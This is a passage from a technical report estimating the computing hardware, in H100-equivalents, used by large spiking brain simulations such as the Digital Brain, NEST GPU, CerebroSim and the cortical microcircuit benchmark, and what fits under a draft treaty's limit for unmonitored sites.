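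The GPUs ran at a small fraction of their peak arithmetic speed. In an earlier account, *Digital Twin Brain*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) report the speed of each stage of the calculation. Adding up incoming spikes ran at about 2 to 5 billion FLOP/s per GPU, or 0.02% to 0.05% of the chip's peak, and even the most efficient stage stayed below 2%. They conclude that memory access and communication, rather than computing speed, limit the simulation.

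Two other results support this. When the neurons fired four times as often, the simulation took less than twice as long, which means much of the time must go to work that doesn't depend on the number of spikes. In tests on a single GPU, switching from 32-bit to 64-bit numbers never slowed the program by more than about 23%, and it made the program somewhat faster in two of the ten comparisons.

The single-GPU tests also suggest how much time a large machine loses to communication. One GPU ran 5 million neurons, with 100 connections each, about nine times slower than real time. The full network, which averaged 6.1 million neurons per GPU and had nearly three times as many connections per neuron, ran 65 times slower than real time. The extra connections account for some of the difference. Much of the rest was probably time spent waiting, since every GPU had to receive spikes from the others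 and the network could run only as fast as its slowest GPU.

Realistic wiring increased the waiting time because some parts of the brain have far more connections than others, so a simple division of the neurons leaves a few GPUs with most of the traffic. Lu and colleagues wrote a program that puts strongly connected neurons on the same GPU, which cut the heaviest traffic by up to about half. They also sorted the GPUs into groups. A GPU that has spikes for another group sends them to a "bridge" GPU in its own group, which passes them on. This reduces the number of separate messages to roughly the square root of what it was. For comparison, the team built an artificial brain with unrealistic wiring, in which each small region connects to only two neighbours, and it ran much faster.

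It is unclear whether the full network stored each of its connections. Golosio and colleagues write that the Digital Brain does not store information about individual synapses. Lu and colleagues, however, describe a table with a row for every connection, which lists the sending neuron, its GPU, the receiving neuron and two weights. A row takes 18 bytes:

23.9 trillion × 18 bytes = 430 terabytes

The 14,012 GPUs had only 224 terabytes of memory in total, so the full network cannot have fitted there in that form. The team may have stored the table more compactly or kept part of it in the cluster's ordinary memory, or Golosio and colleagues may be right.

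### What the team fitted to brain scans

The Digital Brain is unusual among large simulations because it is based on one person, Jianfeng Feng, who leads the project. The team used a scan of his grey matter to set the number of neurons in each of 23,863 voxels, which are cubes 3 millimetres a side. They used another scan, which traced the bundles of nerve fibres between voxels, to set the chance that a neuron in one voxel connects to a neuron in another. The wiring between the layers of the cortex came from studies of cats. The software picked individual connections at random within these limits.

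The team then adjusted the strengths of the synapses to match functional MRI, which records changes in blood oxygen as a rough sign of neural activity. Such data can't determine trillions of individual strengths, so the team gave each group of similar neurons in a voxel a shared distribution of strengths. It fitted these distributions on a much smaller network, with 200 million neurons and about 20 billion connections, and then drew the strengths for the full-size network from them.

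At rest, the simulated blood signal had an average correlation of 0.93 with Feng's. The fitting method corrects the model toward the data after every scan, so a high correlation mostly means that the model can follow a signal it has already been given. The team also shifted the two signals by the time lag that gave the best match, which can raise the correlation.

In a second, harder test, Feng looked at pictures in the scanner and rated how pleasant he found each one. The team fed his recorded activity into the model's primary visual area and let the signal spread through the rest of the brain. The average correlation was 0.53 across the brain, but only about 0.35 in the brainstem. The team also trained a simple statistical model to predict Feng's ratings from his real brain activity, then gave it the simulated activity. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.575 with his actual ratings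 over 30 trials.

This is evidence that the coarse map of Feng's fibres carries some information about how activity spreads through his brain. The model is still far from an emulation. A typical voxel in the cortex held about 830,000 neurons, and the scanner recorded one number for all of them every 0.8 seconds, so very many different networks would produce the same scan. The diffusion scan cannot show which way a fibre carries signals. The model's synapses also do not change with experience, so it could not store a memory of the pictures.

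### NEST GPU and the projection for JUPITER

NEST GPU is a version of the NEST simulator that runs on graphics chips and stores every synapse. Golosio and colleagues tested how far it scales on Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer with four A100s per node. Their test network did not model brain anatomy. Each neuron received 11,250 connections, a realistic number for cortex, from randomly chosen neurons and fired about 8 times per second.

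The paper contains three kinds of result, which are easy to confuse.

| Result | Machine | Neurons | Synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 1,024 A100s | 230 million | 2.59 trillion |
| Dry run | Equivalent of 16,384 A100s | 3.7 billion | 41 trillion |
| Projection | JUPITER | 20 billion | 100 trillion |

The simulated network had about a fortieth as many synapses as the projected one. Golosio and colleagues plot its real-time factor but don't give the number. They report that turning off spike recording shortened the simulation by about 20% with their fastest settings.

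They used dry runs because the rules of CINECA, the consortium that operates Leonardo, didn't allow them to run anything larger. In a dry run, each of four GPUs builds the part of a huge network that it would hold if thousands of other GPUs were building the rest. This works because NEST GPU builds its networks without communication between processes. A dry run measures how much memory each GPU needs and how long construction takes, but it doesn't measure simulation speed because no neurons fire.

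The dry runs agreed well with the real ones where the team could compare them. At 256 nodes, construction times differed by less than 10%. Memory use was slightly higher in the real runs when the program kept most of its lookup tables on the GPUs.

Those tables might have stopped the network from growing. Each GPU needs a list of the neurons on other GPUs that send it spikes, and in a random network the list grows as the team adds GPUs. Golosio and colleagues can move parts of the list to ordinary memory, which frees GPU memory but slows the simulation. With the setting that saves the most GPU memory, the amount needed on each GPU stopped rising at around 12,000 GPUs. By then there were more GPUs than connections per neuron, so a neuron could have targets on only a fraction of the GPUs, and each GPU copied only the entries it needed. The dry runs suggest that all 3,456 nodes of Leonardo could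 hold 35 trillion synapses and build the network in about a minute and a half.

The projection for JUPITER goes beyond even the dry runs. All the simulations in the paper ran on Leonardo and a smaller German cluster. JUPITER has about 24,000 GH200 chips, each of which combines a GPU of the H100's generation with a general-purpose processor. Spreading 100 trillion synapses over them gives:

100 trillion ÷ 24,000 = 4.2 billion synapses per chip

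The team's densest network on Leonardo had 3.8 billion synapses per GPU. JUPITER's GPUs have 96 gigabytes of memory each, compared with 64 on Leonardo, so the projection looks reasonable as an estimate of capacity.

It is less clear that the network would be the size of a human cortex. A network of 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses would have 5,000 connections per neuron, fewer than half as many as the test network. Golosio and colleagues also describe Leonardo's 35 trillion synapses as about 10% of those in the human cortex. By that count, the cortex has about 350 trillion synapses, and JUPITER would hold less than a third of them.

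The researchers give no estimate of how fast such a network would run. They expect realistic wiring to help, since many of a neuron's connections are local and only a few neurons send signals to distant regions. But the software doesn't yet take advantage of this automatically, so users have to decide how to distribute the neurons among the GPUs.

### CerebroSim on LineShine

The largest of these simulations by number of synapses is CerebroSim. Feng and colleagues ran it on LineShine, an exascale supercomputer in Shenzhen whose chief designer is a co-author. LineShine has no GPUs. Each of its 22,680 nodes has two processors with 304 cores each, 64 gigabytes of fast memory and 512 gigabytes of slower, ordinary memory.

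The model has 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and 100 trillion synapses. As in the Digital Brain, the number of neurons in each voxel and the chance of a connection between voxels come from brain scans. Feng and colleagues simulated a healthy brain and one with epilepsy, and found that neurons fired more irregularly in the epileptic one. They do not report how well the model matches any person's scans, and they acknowledge an apparent mismatch between the output of spiking simulations and functional MRI.

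The full simulation used 18,432 nodes and sustained 24.44 quadrillion FLOP/s. As a share of those nodes' peak speed with 64-bit numbers:

24.44 quadrillion ÷ (18,432 × 120.6 trillion) = 1.1%

The computation took about 2,900 seconds, or 48 minutes. Feng and colleagues do not give the biological time it covered, so readers cannot calculate a real-time factor from the paper. The number of operations is not enough to work out the biological time either. At the sustained speed, 48 minutes comes to about 7 × 10^19 FLOP. With the 10 FLOP per neuron and step that Kunkel and colleagues assumed, updating 86 billion neurons every 0.1 milliseconds would take 8.6 × 10^15 FLOP per biological second. On that assumption, the run would have covered more than two hours of brain activity, but it almost certainly covered much less, because delivering spikes also takes arithmetic and the program may do more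 work per neuron.

When Feng and colleagues enlarged the network and the machine together, from 144 nodes to 18,432, the main phase of the simulation kept 91% of its efficiency. With the time to start up and finish included, the whole simulation kept 77%. The full network needed at least 4,608 nodes to fit in memory, and it ran about 3.8 times faster on four times as many nodes.

A network half the size scaled less well. It kept 93% of its efficiency when the node count rose from 2,304 to 9,216, but only 71% at 18,432, because each node had too little computing to do while it waited for messages. The full network would probably reach the same limit on a machine about twice the size. If so, adding nodes would soon become an inefficient way to bring it closer to real time.

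### Delay-aware messaging

CerebroSim scaled this far largely because of how it sends spikes. It ran as 294,912 processes, 16 per node. A typical process had to send its spikes to about 19,000 others, in messages that averaged only 357 bytes. Network links work efficiently with packets of several thousand bytes, so messages this small would use only about 4% of a link's capacity.

The program therefore combines messages by sending spikes through a series of relays. Each relay keeps the spikes meant for its own neurons, groups the others by their next stop, and sends each group on as one packet.

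The delays between neurons give the program time to do this. In the simulation, messages were due an average of 76 steps after the neuron fired, and the longest delay was 354 steps. In each step, the program first sends the spikes that cannot wait. It then uses any spare capacity to send spikes that are due later, and the receiving process holds them until the right step. The processors can continue calculating while the spikes are being sent. Every spike reaches its target neuron at the same simulated time as it would without this method, so the model's behaviour doesn't change.

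This improved the whole program's performance by 59% to 262% over a version that sent every spike to every process. Part of the gain came from no longer sorting through irrelevant spikes, which had slowed the 2014 network on the K computer.

This method would also work for an emulation, since real axons have delays too. It relaxes the limit that the shortest delay places on speed but does not remove it, because every step still has some urgent messages. A real-time simulation with steps of 0.1 milliseconds would have 100 microseconds to deliver them. LineShine's network takes about 1 microsecond to pass a message over a single hop, so transmission should fit within that time. It would be harder for nearly 300,000 processes to also finish their calculations and pack and unpack their messages in the same 100 microseconds.

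### Why an emulation cannot regenerate its synapses

CerebroSim can also run without storing its synapses. When a neuron fires, the program computes a seed from the neuron's identity number, the group of connections it belongs to and a few other values. A random number generator uses the seed to produce the neuron's targets, weights and delays, which are the same each time it fires. The program needs to store only the rules for generating connections and an index of which neurons have targets on each process.

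Feng and colleagues measured the savings on 144 nodes by simulating a piece of the brain small enough to fit on them. Removing useless entries from the index cut memory use to 65.0% of the original, and regenerating the synapses cut it to 21.8%. They say the extra computing had a negligible effect on running time.

This works because the researchers need only the right statistics, so any seed will do. An emulation needs one particular set of connections. In principle, somebody could look for a seed that happened to generate them, but a 64-bit seed can produce only about 1.8 × 10^19 different networks. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes 37 bits, so a plain list of the targets of 100 trillion synapses takes:

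100 trillion × 37 bits = about 460 terabytes

A more efficient format could shorten the list of connections, because most are local and wiring follows some general rules. But a random seed and a few rules could replace the list only if the details of a person's wiring did not matter.

An emulation may not need to store every connection. If the connections of the cerebellum's tiny granule cells were interchangeable, for example, it could generate those at random and store only the rest. Nobody knows how much of the brain has interchangeable connections. The cerebellum's neurons also have only about 29% of the connections in the Digital Brain, so this would save less storage than their huge number might suggest.

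Learning causes a second problem. Feng and colleagues regenerate only static synapses, whose strengths never change. They left learning out of the model because they think there is too little biological evidence to set its parameters for a whole brain. Once a synapse changes, the program has to store the new strength, or it will regenerate the old one at the next spike. A program could store only the changes and regenerate everything else. This would save memory as long as few synapses had changed, but an emulation would start with a lifetime of changes.

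Software that stores its synapses may still depend on random wiring to build the network. In NEST GPU, the process that sends spikes and the process that receives them need matching lists of connected neurons. Each generates its list by running the same random number generator from the same seed, so the two do not need to communicate during construction. An emulation would have to read its connections from files. Golosio and colleagues leave to future work both the efficient loading of complete wiring diagrams and support for synapses that appear and disappear across several GPUs.

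LineShine would probably have enough memory for an emulation's synapses. The 18,432 nodes in the full run had 10.6 petabytes, while 100 trillion synapses at 25 bytes each would take 2.5. CerebroSim's own data structures might need more. Suppose the minimum of 4,608 nodes already depended on regenerating the synapses. Storing them, but keeping the compressed index, would take about three times as much memory, going by the measurements on 144 nodes:

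4,608 × 65.0 ÷ 21.8 = about 13,700 nodes

That is still well within the machine's capacity. A computer large enough to store a human-sized network therefore already exists, and regeneration reduces the number of nodes needed to simulate one.

### The machines in H100-equivalents

Lu and colleagues do not name their GPU, though they programmed it with tools made by AMD. They rate it at 10.8 trillion FLOP/s without giving the bit length. If the figure is for 32-bit numbers, the TPP is:

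10.8 × 32 = 346

14,012 × 346 ÷ 15,840 = 306 H100-equivalents

If it is for 64-bit numbers, the cluster's rating doubles to about 610. The 2023 account gives a lower clock speed, which would reduce either rating by about a sixth.

For LineShine, 64-bit speed gives:

120.6 × 64 = 7,718 per node

18,432 × 7,718 ÷ 15,840 = about 9,000 H100-equivalents

4,608 × 7,718 ÷ 15,840 = about 2,200 H100-equivalents

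The whole machine comes to about 11,000. These are minimum figures because TPP uses the highest score, and LineShine's processors have matrix units that may be more than four times as fast with 16-bit numbers as with 64-bit ones.

JUPITER's 24,000 GH200 chips are about 24,000 H100-equivalents, because a GH200 has about the same 16-bit speed as an H100. The 1,024 A100s that Golosio and colleagues used are about 320 H100-equivalents, if Leonardo's custom version of the A100 has the standard 16-bit speed.

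| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | H100-equivalents | Real-time factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Brain | 86 billion | 23.9 to 47.8 trillion | 306 to 610 | 65 to 119 |
| NEST GPU on Leonardo | 230 million | 2.59 trillion | 320 | Only on a graph |
| NEST GPU on JUPITER (projected) | 20 billion | 100 trillion | 24,000 | No estimate |
| CerebroSim on LineShine | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 9,000 | Unknown |

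The Digital Brain has a low rating partly because its wiring is sparse. Lu and colleagues estimate that simulating ten times as many connections would take about nine times the hardware, which would be 2,800 to 5,500 H100-equivalents. That network would have 239 trillion connections, more than twice as many as CerebroSim.

The ratings also depend on how much memory each machine has relative to its computing speed. The next table shows the rating each machine would have if it were scaled up or down, using the same parts, to store 100 trillion synapses at 25 bytes each.

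| Hardware | Memory counted | H100-equivalents for 2.5 petabytes |
|---|---|---|
| LineShine nodes, all memory | 576 GB per node | 2,100 |
| Digital Brain GPUs | 16 GB per GPU | 3,400 to 6,800 |
| Leonardo A100s | 64 GB per GPU | 12,300 |
| LineShine nodes, fast memory only | 64 GB per node | 19,000 |
| JUPITER GH200s | 96 GB per GPU | 26,000 |
| H100s | 80 GB per GPU | 31,250 |

Because computing speed has grown faster than memory, storing the same synapses on newer GPUs requires a machine with a higher rating. Putting them in ordinary memory avoids most of this increase, but ordinary memory is slower. In Feng and colleagues' tests, spikes arrived soonest when both the synapses and their index were in fast memory. On LineShine's nodes, keeping all 100 trillion synapses and their index in fast memory would require a machine rated about nine times as high as one that used all the available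 memory.

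## Networks that run in real time on a few chips

Four chips with a combined rating of about 1.4 H100-equivalents can simulate a small patch of cortex more than 20 times faster than real time. Hardware under the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents for unmonitored sites can also simulate networks hundreds of times larger, but researchers have so far run networks of that size only slower than real time.

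### The cortical microcircuit

Most of the speed records were set with the benchmark network that Schöfmann and colleagues used, which has about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann introduced this full-size model of a square millimetre of cortex in 2014. Because it is full-size, it removed the doubt about how much scaling down had changed the activity of earlier models of such patches.

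The model was also slow at first, taking several minutes to compute one second of activity. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) describes how teams around the world then competed to run it faster, which made it the field's standard benchmark. A valid entry must reproduce the firing rates, irregularity and correlations of the reference version. Most entries advance in steps of 0.1 milliseconds.

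The table gives the main results. The H100-equivalents are estimates from the chips' published speeds.

| Year | Hardware | Real-time factor | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 12 servers with two Intel processors each | 2.47 | 0.05 |
| 2018 | One NVIDIA V100 | 1.84 | 0.13 |
| 2019 | 12 SpiNNaker boards | 1.00 | Below 0.1 |
| 2021 | One NVIDIA Titan RTX | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| 2022 | Two servers with two AMD processors each | 0.53 | 0.03 |
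| 2022 | 345 FPGAs in an IBM INC-3000 | 0.25 | Below 1 |
| 2023 | One NVIDIA RTX 4090 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| 2023 | 35 FPGA boards (neuroAIx) | 0.05 | Below 1 |
| 2026 | Four Graphcore IPUs | 0.044 | 1.4 |

SpiNNaker, a computer built for brain simulation, links thousands of small, low-power processor cores. Its designers meant it to run in real time with steps of 1 millisecond. In 2018 it had to run this benchmark 20 times slower than real time, because the benchmark used steps of 0.1 milliseconds and the software divided the work badly. A year later, the same kind of chip ran it in real time with new software.

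Ordinary hardware soon passed it. In 2022 a single server with two 64-core processors reached a factor of 0.67, and a year later the RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, reached 0.27. NeuroAIx used FPGAs, which are chips whose circuits the user can reconfigure, with a special circuit for routing spikes. Changing the neuron model on such a system often means redesigning the circuits. An FPGA's rating depends on what the user has loaded.

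Schöfmann and colleagues set the present record of 22.7 times real time with four of Graphcore's IPUs, which are commercial AI chips. At this speed, simulating a day of the patch's activity takes about an hour. A new neuron model compiles in seconds. The energy they report implies that the four chips together draw about 290 watts, less than many single GPUs.

BrainScaleS, a German analogue system, gives every neuron its own electrical circuit and runs about 10,000 times faster than real time. But Senk and colleagues note that only a reduced version of the benchmark fits on it. Its chips would also be hard to rate in H100-equivalents, because their circuits use currents and voltages to compute what a digital chip computes with multiplications.

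Much of the progress came from better chips. Senk and colleagues found that the real-time factor of conventional processors and GPUs fell roughly with the square of the chip's process size. They thought such hardware would struggle to reach a real-time factor of 0.1 without better algorithms. Under the draft treaty's restrictions on chip research, further speedups would have to come mainly from software, as SpiNNaker's twentyfold gain did.

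The benchmark is easier than emulating the same patch. Its synapses never change, and a simulation passes if its statistics are right, even if every individual spike is wrong. Senk and colleagues report that the correlations stay the same when all the synapses in a group have the same strength. A mathematical theory can predict the average rates and correlations without simulating any neurons. Some fast entries used such shortcuts, including the INC-3000 software, which regenerated its connections instead of storing them. Schöfmann and colleagues stored every synapse, which makes their record more relevant to emulation, but those synapses were also fixed. Senk and colleagues expect even a network of this size to run slower than the records once it includes learning.

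### Why adding chips can slow a simulation

When Schöfmann and colleagues doubled their system to eight IPUs, the best speed fell from 22.7 to 15.6 times real time. The time available for each step explains why:

100 microseconds ÷ 22.7 = 4.4 microseconds per step on four chips

100 microseconds ÷ 15.6 = 6.4 microseconds per step on eight chips

With four chips, each core had only about 13 neurons, and updating them was already the quickest part of the step. Using eight chips halved that work but saved little time. One Graphcore machine holds four chips, so spikes also had to travel between two machines. The longer exchange happened in every step and added more time than the extra cores saved.

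Clusters of ordinary servers behave similarly. In a 2018 study with 32 servers available, the benchmark ran fastest on 12. Three servers took 4.58 seconds to simulate one second of biological time. Using 12 less than doubled that speed and raised the energy used per synaptic event by 70%. In 2022, using two servers instead of one made the simulation only about a quarter faster.

Many researchers in the field would like to run the microcircuit 100 times faster than real time, which would leave 1 microsecond for each step. An older InfiniBand network, the kind that connects many supercomputers, takes about 5 microseconds just to deliver a message, and a modern one takes about 0.5. GPUs have a further delay because the processor has to launch each piece of work separately. Senk and colleagues put this at 2.5 microseconds or more per launch. GeNN, one of the fastest GPU simulators, makes four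 launches per step:

4 × 2.5 = 10 microseconds per step, or at most 10 times real time

Fewer launches would reduce that part of the delay, as would a design like the IPU's, in which the whole sequence of operations is compiled in advance. A faster GPU would not reduce it.

Such delays matter less in larger networks, where each chip has more to compute, but other problems grow. *Telling neuronal apples from oranges* (2019), which modelled the performance of several kinds of brain simulation, predicted that as the number of neurons grew, network delay and memory bandwidth would become severe bottlenecks for simulations of both detailed and simple neurons.

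### The macaque visual cortex

The best-studied example of a larger network joins 32 patches like the microcircuit, one for each vision-related area of a macaque's cortex. It has 4.13 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses. Neuron density varies by area, as it does in the animal, and the connections between areas are based on axon-tracing studies. About a third of the synapses link one area to another. Strengthening these links changes the network's behaviour from low, steady firing (its "ground state") to irregular bursts like those recorded in lightly anaesthetised monkeys.

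Golosio and colleagues ran the bursting version on 32 V100 GPUs, one per area, at about one-fifteenth of real-time speed. Measured by 16-bit speed, these GPUs equal 4 H100-equivalents, a quarter of the treaty's limit.

Comparing the macaque model with the microcircuit gives a rough estimate of how much of that slowness comes from joining the patches. A macaque area had about 2.5 times as many synapses as the microcircuit, but the macaque model ran about eight times slower than the microcircuit had on a single V100 in 2018. If run time grows in proportion to the number of synapses, communication, uneven activity and differences between the two programs account for the remaining factor of about three.

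The macaque model ran at about the same speed on 32 newer A100 GPUs, rated at 10 H100-equivalents, as on the V100s. An A100 has enough memory for several areas, so Golosio and colleagues also ran the whole model on eight A100s, or 2.5 H100-equivalents, but it was slower. Faster links between the GPUs inside each server gave no major gain either, because messages between servers still limited the speed.

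Memory does not have to set a minimum number of chips if the software regenerates synapses instead of storing them. In 2021, James Knight and Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex ran the macaque model on a single GPU this way. Storing its synapses at 25 bytes each would have taken about 600 gigabytes. A large random network can therefore run on very little hardware, but this run was far slower than real time, and an emulation could not use the same method.

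### Waiting for the slowest machine

Lober, Diesmann and Kunkel (2026), in *Exploiting network topology in brain-scale simulations of spiking neural networks*, timed the macaque model on clusters of ordinary servers and found that the servers spent most of the communication time waiting for the slowest one to finish its calculations. Exchanging messages took only a small part of that time, although researchers had long assumed that large simulations were slow because messages took time to cross the network.

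Their model of the problem is simple. Suppose the time a server needs for one step varies around an average μ with a standard deviation σ. If *M* servers must all finish before any can continue, the expected time for *S* steps is:

S × (μ + ξσ)

Here ξ is how many standard deviations the slowest server's time is likely to be above the average. For normally distributed times, ξ is about 1.8 with 16 servers and 2.6 with 128. Adding servers therefore lengthens the wait even if each one works as fast as before.

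Lober and colleagues reduced the waiting by giving each brain area its own server. Spikes within an area can arrive after 0.1 milliseconds, but those between areas take at least 1 millisecond in their version of the model, so the servers need to exchange spikes only every tenth step. Each server's slow and fast steps partly cancel out between exchanges. In theory, synchronising every *D* steps divides the waiting time by the square root of *D*, so synchronising every ten steps should cut it by 68%.

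It fell by 48% in a test network of 128 areas. The theory assumes that a server's slow steps come at random, but in practice a server could stay slow for thousands of steps in a row. The new arrangement also cut the time to deliver spikes by 25%, because more of a neuron's targets were next to each other in one server's memory.

On the real macaque model in its ground state, the method gave a 42% speed-up with 32 servers of the German cluster JURECA-DC, rated at about 0.6 H100-equivalents in total. It made little difference for the same model on the older SuperMUC-NG. The areas differ in size and activity, so giving each one its own server makes the load uneven. V2, the busiest area, fired 68% more spikes than average. Its server took 24% longer than average per step on SuperMUC-NG, but only 7% longer on JURECA-DC, whose servers have more cores.

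To make this work, Lober and colleagues lengthened any delay between areas that was shorter than 1 millisecond. They noticed no effect on the network's activity. An emulation would have less freedom to do this, since the exact delays might matter to how a particular brain behaves.

Feng, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *OACM*, avoid that restriction by letting each machine run ahead without waiting for every spike. If a spike arrives late, the software returns the affected neuron to an earlier state and recalculates from there. If the neuron had fired by mistake, the software sends an "anti-spike" to cancel the effect on other neurons. The software has to store each neuron's recent states, but it recalculates only the affected neurons. The team tested it on a model of several areas of a marmoset's brain, using up to 174 servers. Their version ran up to 1.4 times faster than CORTEX, the simulator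 they had modified, and more than 22 times faster than NEST.

These methods speed up simulations of large networks without raising a site's H100-equivalents, so software alone could increase what an unmonitored site can simulate. The gains so far are modest compared with the 15-fold speedup that the macaque model would have needed to run in real time on GPUs.

### How large a network fits under 16 H100-equivalents

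A limit of 16 H100-equivalents is a TPP of 253,440, and an A100's TPP is 4,992:

253,440 ÷ 4,992 = 50.8, so 50 A100s are allowed

In their main scaling tests, Golosio and colleagues put 225,000 neurons and 2.53 billion synapses on each 64-gigabyte A100:

50 × 225,000 = 11 million neurons

50 × 2.53 billion = 127 billion synapses

That is slightly more neurons than the mouse cortex simulated on Fugaku had, and about five times as many synapses, but these neurons would have no branches. At the highest density Golosio and colleagues tested, 50 A100s would hold 190 billion synapses, about a five-hundredth of the 100 trillion in a human brain.

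The results are very different for other hardware. The next table assumes 25 bytes per synapse, except for the IPUs, where it uses the density that Schöfmann and colleagues achieved.

| Hardware | Number allowed | Total memory | Synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphcore IPU | 45 | 42 GB | 3.4 billion |
| RTX 4090, 24 GB | 47 | 1.1 TB | 45 billion |
| H100, 80 GB | 16 | 1.3 TB | 51 billion |
| V100, 16 GB | 126 | 2.0 TB | 81 billion |
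| A100, 64 GB | 50 | 3.2 TB | 127 billion |
| JURECA-DC server, 512 GB | 859 | 470 TB | 19 trillion |

The servers in the last row have ordinary processors, which do little arithmetic relative to their memory. On the K computer, NEST used 96 bytes per synapse, far more than 25. At 96 bytes, the servers would hold about 5 trillion synapses, still roughly 40 times as many as the A100s. A scientist who wanted to simulate the largest possible network without supervision would therefore avoid AI chips. But hundreds of servers would be expensive and conspicuous, and an inspector might want to look at them whatever their rating.

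The version of the treaty's definition that also counts accelerator memory would allow only 20 of the 64-gigabyte A100s but would probably not restrict the ordinary servers.

A network that fits in memory may still be far from real time. Lober and colleagues' test network with 128 areas is a good example, because it was about as large as the one that 50 A100s could hold:

128 × 130,000 neurons × 6,000 synapses = 100 billion synapses

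A simulated network of 100 billion synapses ran on 128 SuperMUC-NG servers, which come to about 2 H100-equivalents, or an eighth of the permitted capacity. Each second of biological time took 15.7 seconds to simulate, compared with 22.7 seconds under the older way of distributing neurons. The neurons were even simpler than usual, since they fired on a fixed schedule whatever input they received. Neurons that responded to their input would take longer to update.

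Using the other seven-eighths might not bring it to real time. When Lober and colleagues enlarged the network and the cluster together from 16 areas to 128, the real-time factor rose from 8.5 to 15.7, even though each server's workload stayed the same. They think more powerful servers may bring real time "into sight", but warn that communication could then become the limit again.

The IPUs have the opposite problem. Their on-chip memory makes them fast, but 45 of them could hold only about 11 microcircuits. Schöfmann and colleagues say the next larger benchmark models, which have at least ten times as many neurons, are hard to fit into such memory. If the speed fell by the same third with every doubling of the system, 45 chips would still run about six times faster than real time:

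22.7 × 0.69^3.5 = about 6

This is a crude guess, because the network stayed the same size when the test went from four chips to eight. But it suggests that an unmonitored site could simulate a few billion synapses in real time with existing hardware. On present evidence, tens of billions would be too many, at least on GPUs.

### A whole fruit-fly brain

An adult fruit fly's brain is small enough to avoid most of these problems. The FlyWire project's map of one, published in 2024, contains about 140,000 neurons and roughly 50 million synapses. At 25 bytes each, the synapses take up 1.25 gigabytes, so a model with point neurons fits easily in a laptop's memory. The fly brain has almost twice as many neurons as the cortical microcircuit but only a sixth as many synapses.

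*Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) describes a simulation of the whole fly connectome on Loihi 2, Intel's research chip for spiking networks. Unlike the cortical models, it uses wiring from a real animal, so in this respect it is closer to an emulation than simulations many thousands of times larger are. But a wiring diagram doesn't show how strongly each synapse acts or how each neuron responds to its inputs, so models usually fill these gaps with simple rules and give every neuron much the same properties.

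More biological detail could quickly use up the permitted capacity, even for a fly. The mouse cortex on Fugaku needed about 0.0071 H100-equivalents per neuron, after adjusting for its speed. At the same cost, a fly's brain with detailed neurons would need:

140,000 × 0.0071 = about 990 H100-equivalents

The real figure could be much lower. Fly neurons have fewer synapses than those in the mouse model, and the mouse simulation used its hardware inefficiently. If each fly neuron had 1,000 compartments and each compartment took 1,000 FLOP per millisecond, the whole brain would need only 140 trillion FLOP/s, or 0.14 H100-equivalents at full efficiency. Simulating a detailed fly brain in real time could therefore need anything from a single GPU to about 60 times the treaty's limit, depending on how much of each neuron the model has to include and how efficiently the software uses the chips.

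## Published estimates for a human emulation in real time

Nobody has emulated a human brain, so researchers can only estimate how large a computer an emulation would need. Published estimates for real-time speed range from about a hundredth of an H100-equivalent to more hardware than anyone could build. Researchers roughly agree on how many neurons a brain has but disagree about how much of its biology the computer must reproduce, and some of them are answering different questions.

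### Sandberg and Bostrom's levels of detail

Later writers usually start from the figures in Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), which they wrote after a workshop in Oxford. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail, from large functional modules down to quantum effects within molecules. For most levels, they multiply the number of things the model tracks, the FLOP needed to update each one, and the number of updates per second. The last column below converts their totals into a number of chips, assuming each chip runs at its full rated speed.

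| Level | What the model tracks | FLOP/s | Memory (terabytes) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Functional modules | No estimate | No estimate | – |
| 2 | Connections between brain regions | No estimate | 0.00003 | – |
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 50 | 1 |
| 4 | Spiking neurons and synapses | 10^18 | 8,000 | 1,010 |
| 5 | Voltages and ion currents in compartments | 10^22 | 10,000 | 10 million |
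| 6 | Also concentrations of small molecules | 10^25 | 10^6 | 10 billion |
| 7 | Also proteins and gene expression | 10^26 | 10^7 | 100 billion |
| 8 | Also the states of protein complexes | 10^27 | 10^8 | 1 trillion |
| 9 | Also where the complexes are in the cell | 10^30 | 10^9 | 10^15 |
| 10 | Single molecules | 10^43 | 3 × 10^14 | 10^28 |
| 11 | Quantum interactions | No estimate | No estimate | – |

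In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants thought an emulation would need a level between 4 and 6. Two were more optimistic about cruder models, and two thought the first emulations might need level 8 or 9.

The figure for level 4 does not follow from its own inputs. Sandberg and Bostrom assume 10^15 synapses, 10 FLOP per update and 1,000 updates per second:

10^15 × 10 × 1,000 = 10^19 FLOP/s, or 10,100 H100-equivalents

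The often-quoted 10^18 is therefore ten times too low on these assumptions, which include a synapse count ten times the common figure of 100 trillion. With the lower count, 10^18 would be right.

At level 5 the error probably goes the other way, making the printed figure of 10^22 FLOP/s ten times too high. The estimate assumes 10^15 compartments, or 10,000 per neuron, each needing 1,000 FLOP per millisecond, which comes to 10^21 FLOP/s. The printed figure results from counting the 1,000 FLOP for every step of a tenth of a millisecond. An appendix lists a similar model with 1,200 FLOP per compartment and a total of 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, but a Hodgkin-Huxley compartment needs roughly 1,200 FLOP for one millisecond, so the total for a full second should be 1.2 × 10^21. A reasonable estimate for level 5 is 1 to 10 million H100-equivalents.

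The same appendix entry gives the memory as 1.12 × 10^28 bits, although its inputs multiply to 1.12 × 10^17 bits, or 14 petabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues repeat the larger number as the top of the 2008 range for storage, which makes the uncertainty about memory look far greater than it was.

Memory determines how many chips are needed at level 4, while arithmetic does at level 5. Level 4 needs 8,000 terabytes, which would take the memory of 100,000 H100s, at least ten times as many chips as its arithmetic requires. Level 5 needs only a quarter more memory, but its arithmetic would occupy millions of chips. Simulating the emulated person's surroundings would add almost nothing to either total, since Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a convincing virtual environment for all the senses needs several hundred trillion FLOP/s, less than one H100 provides.

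### Matching a brain's abilities

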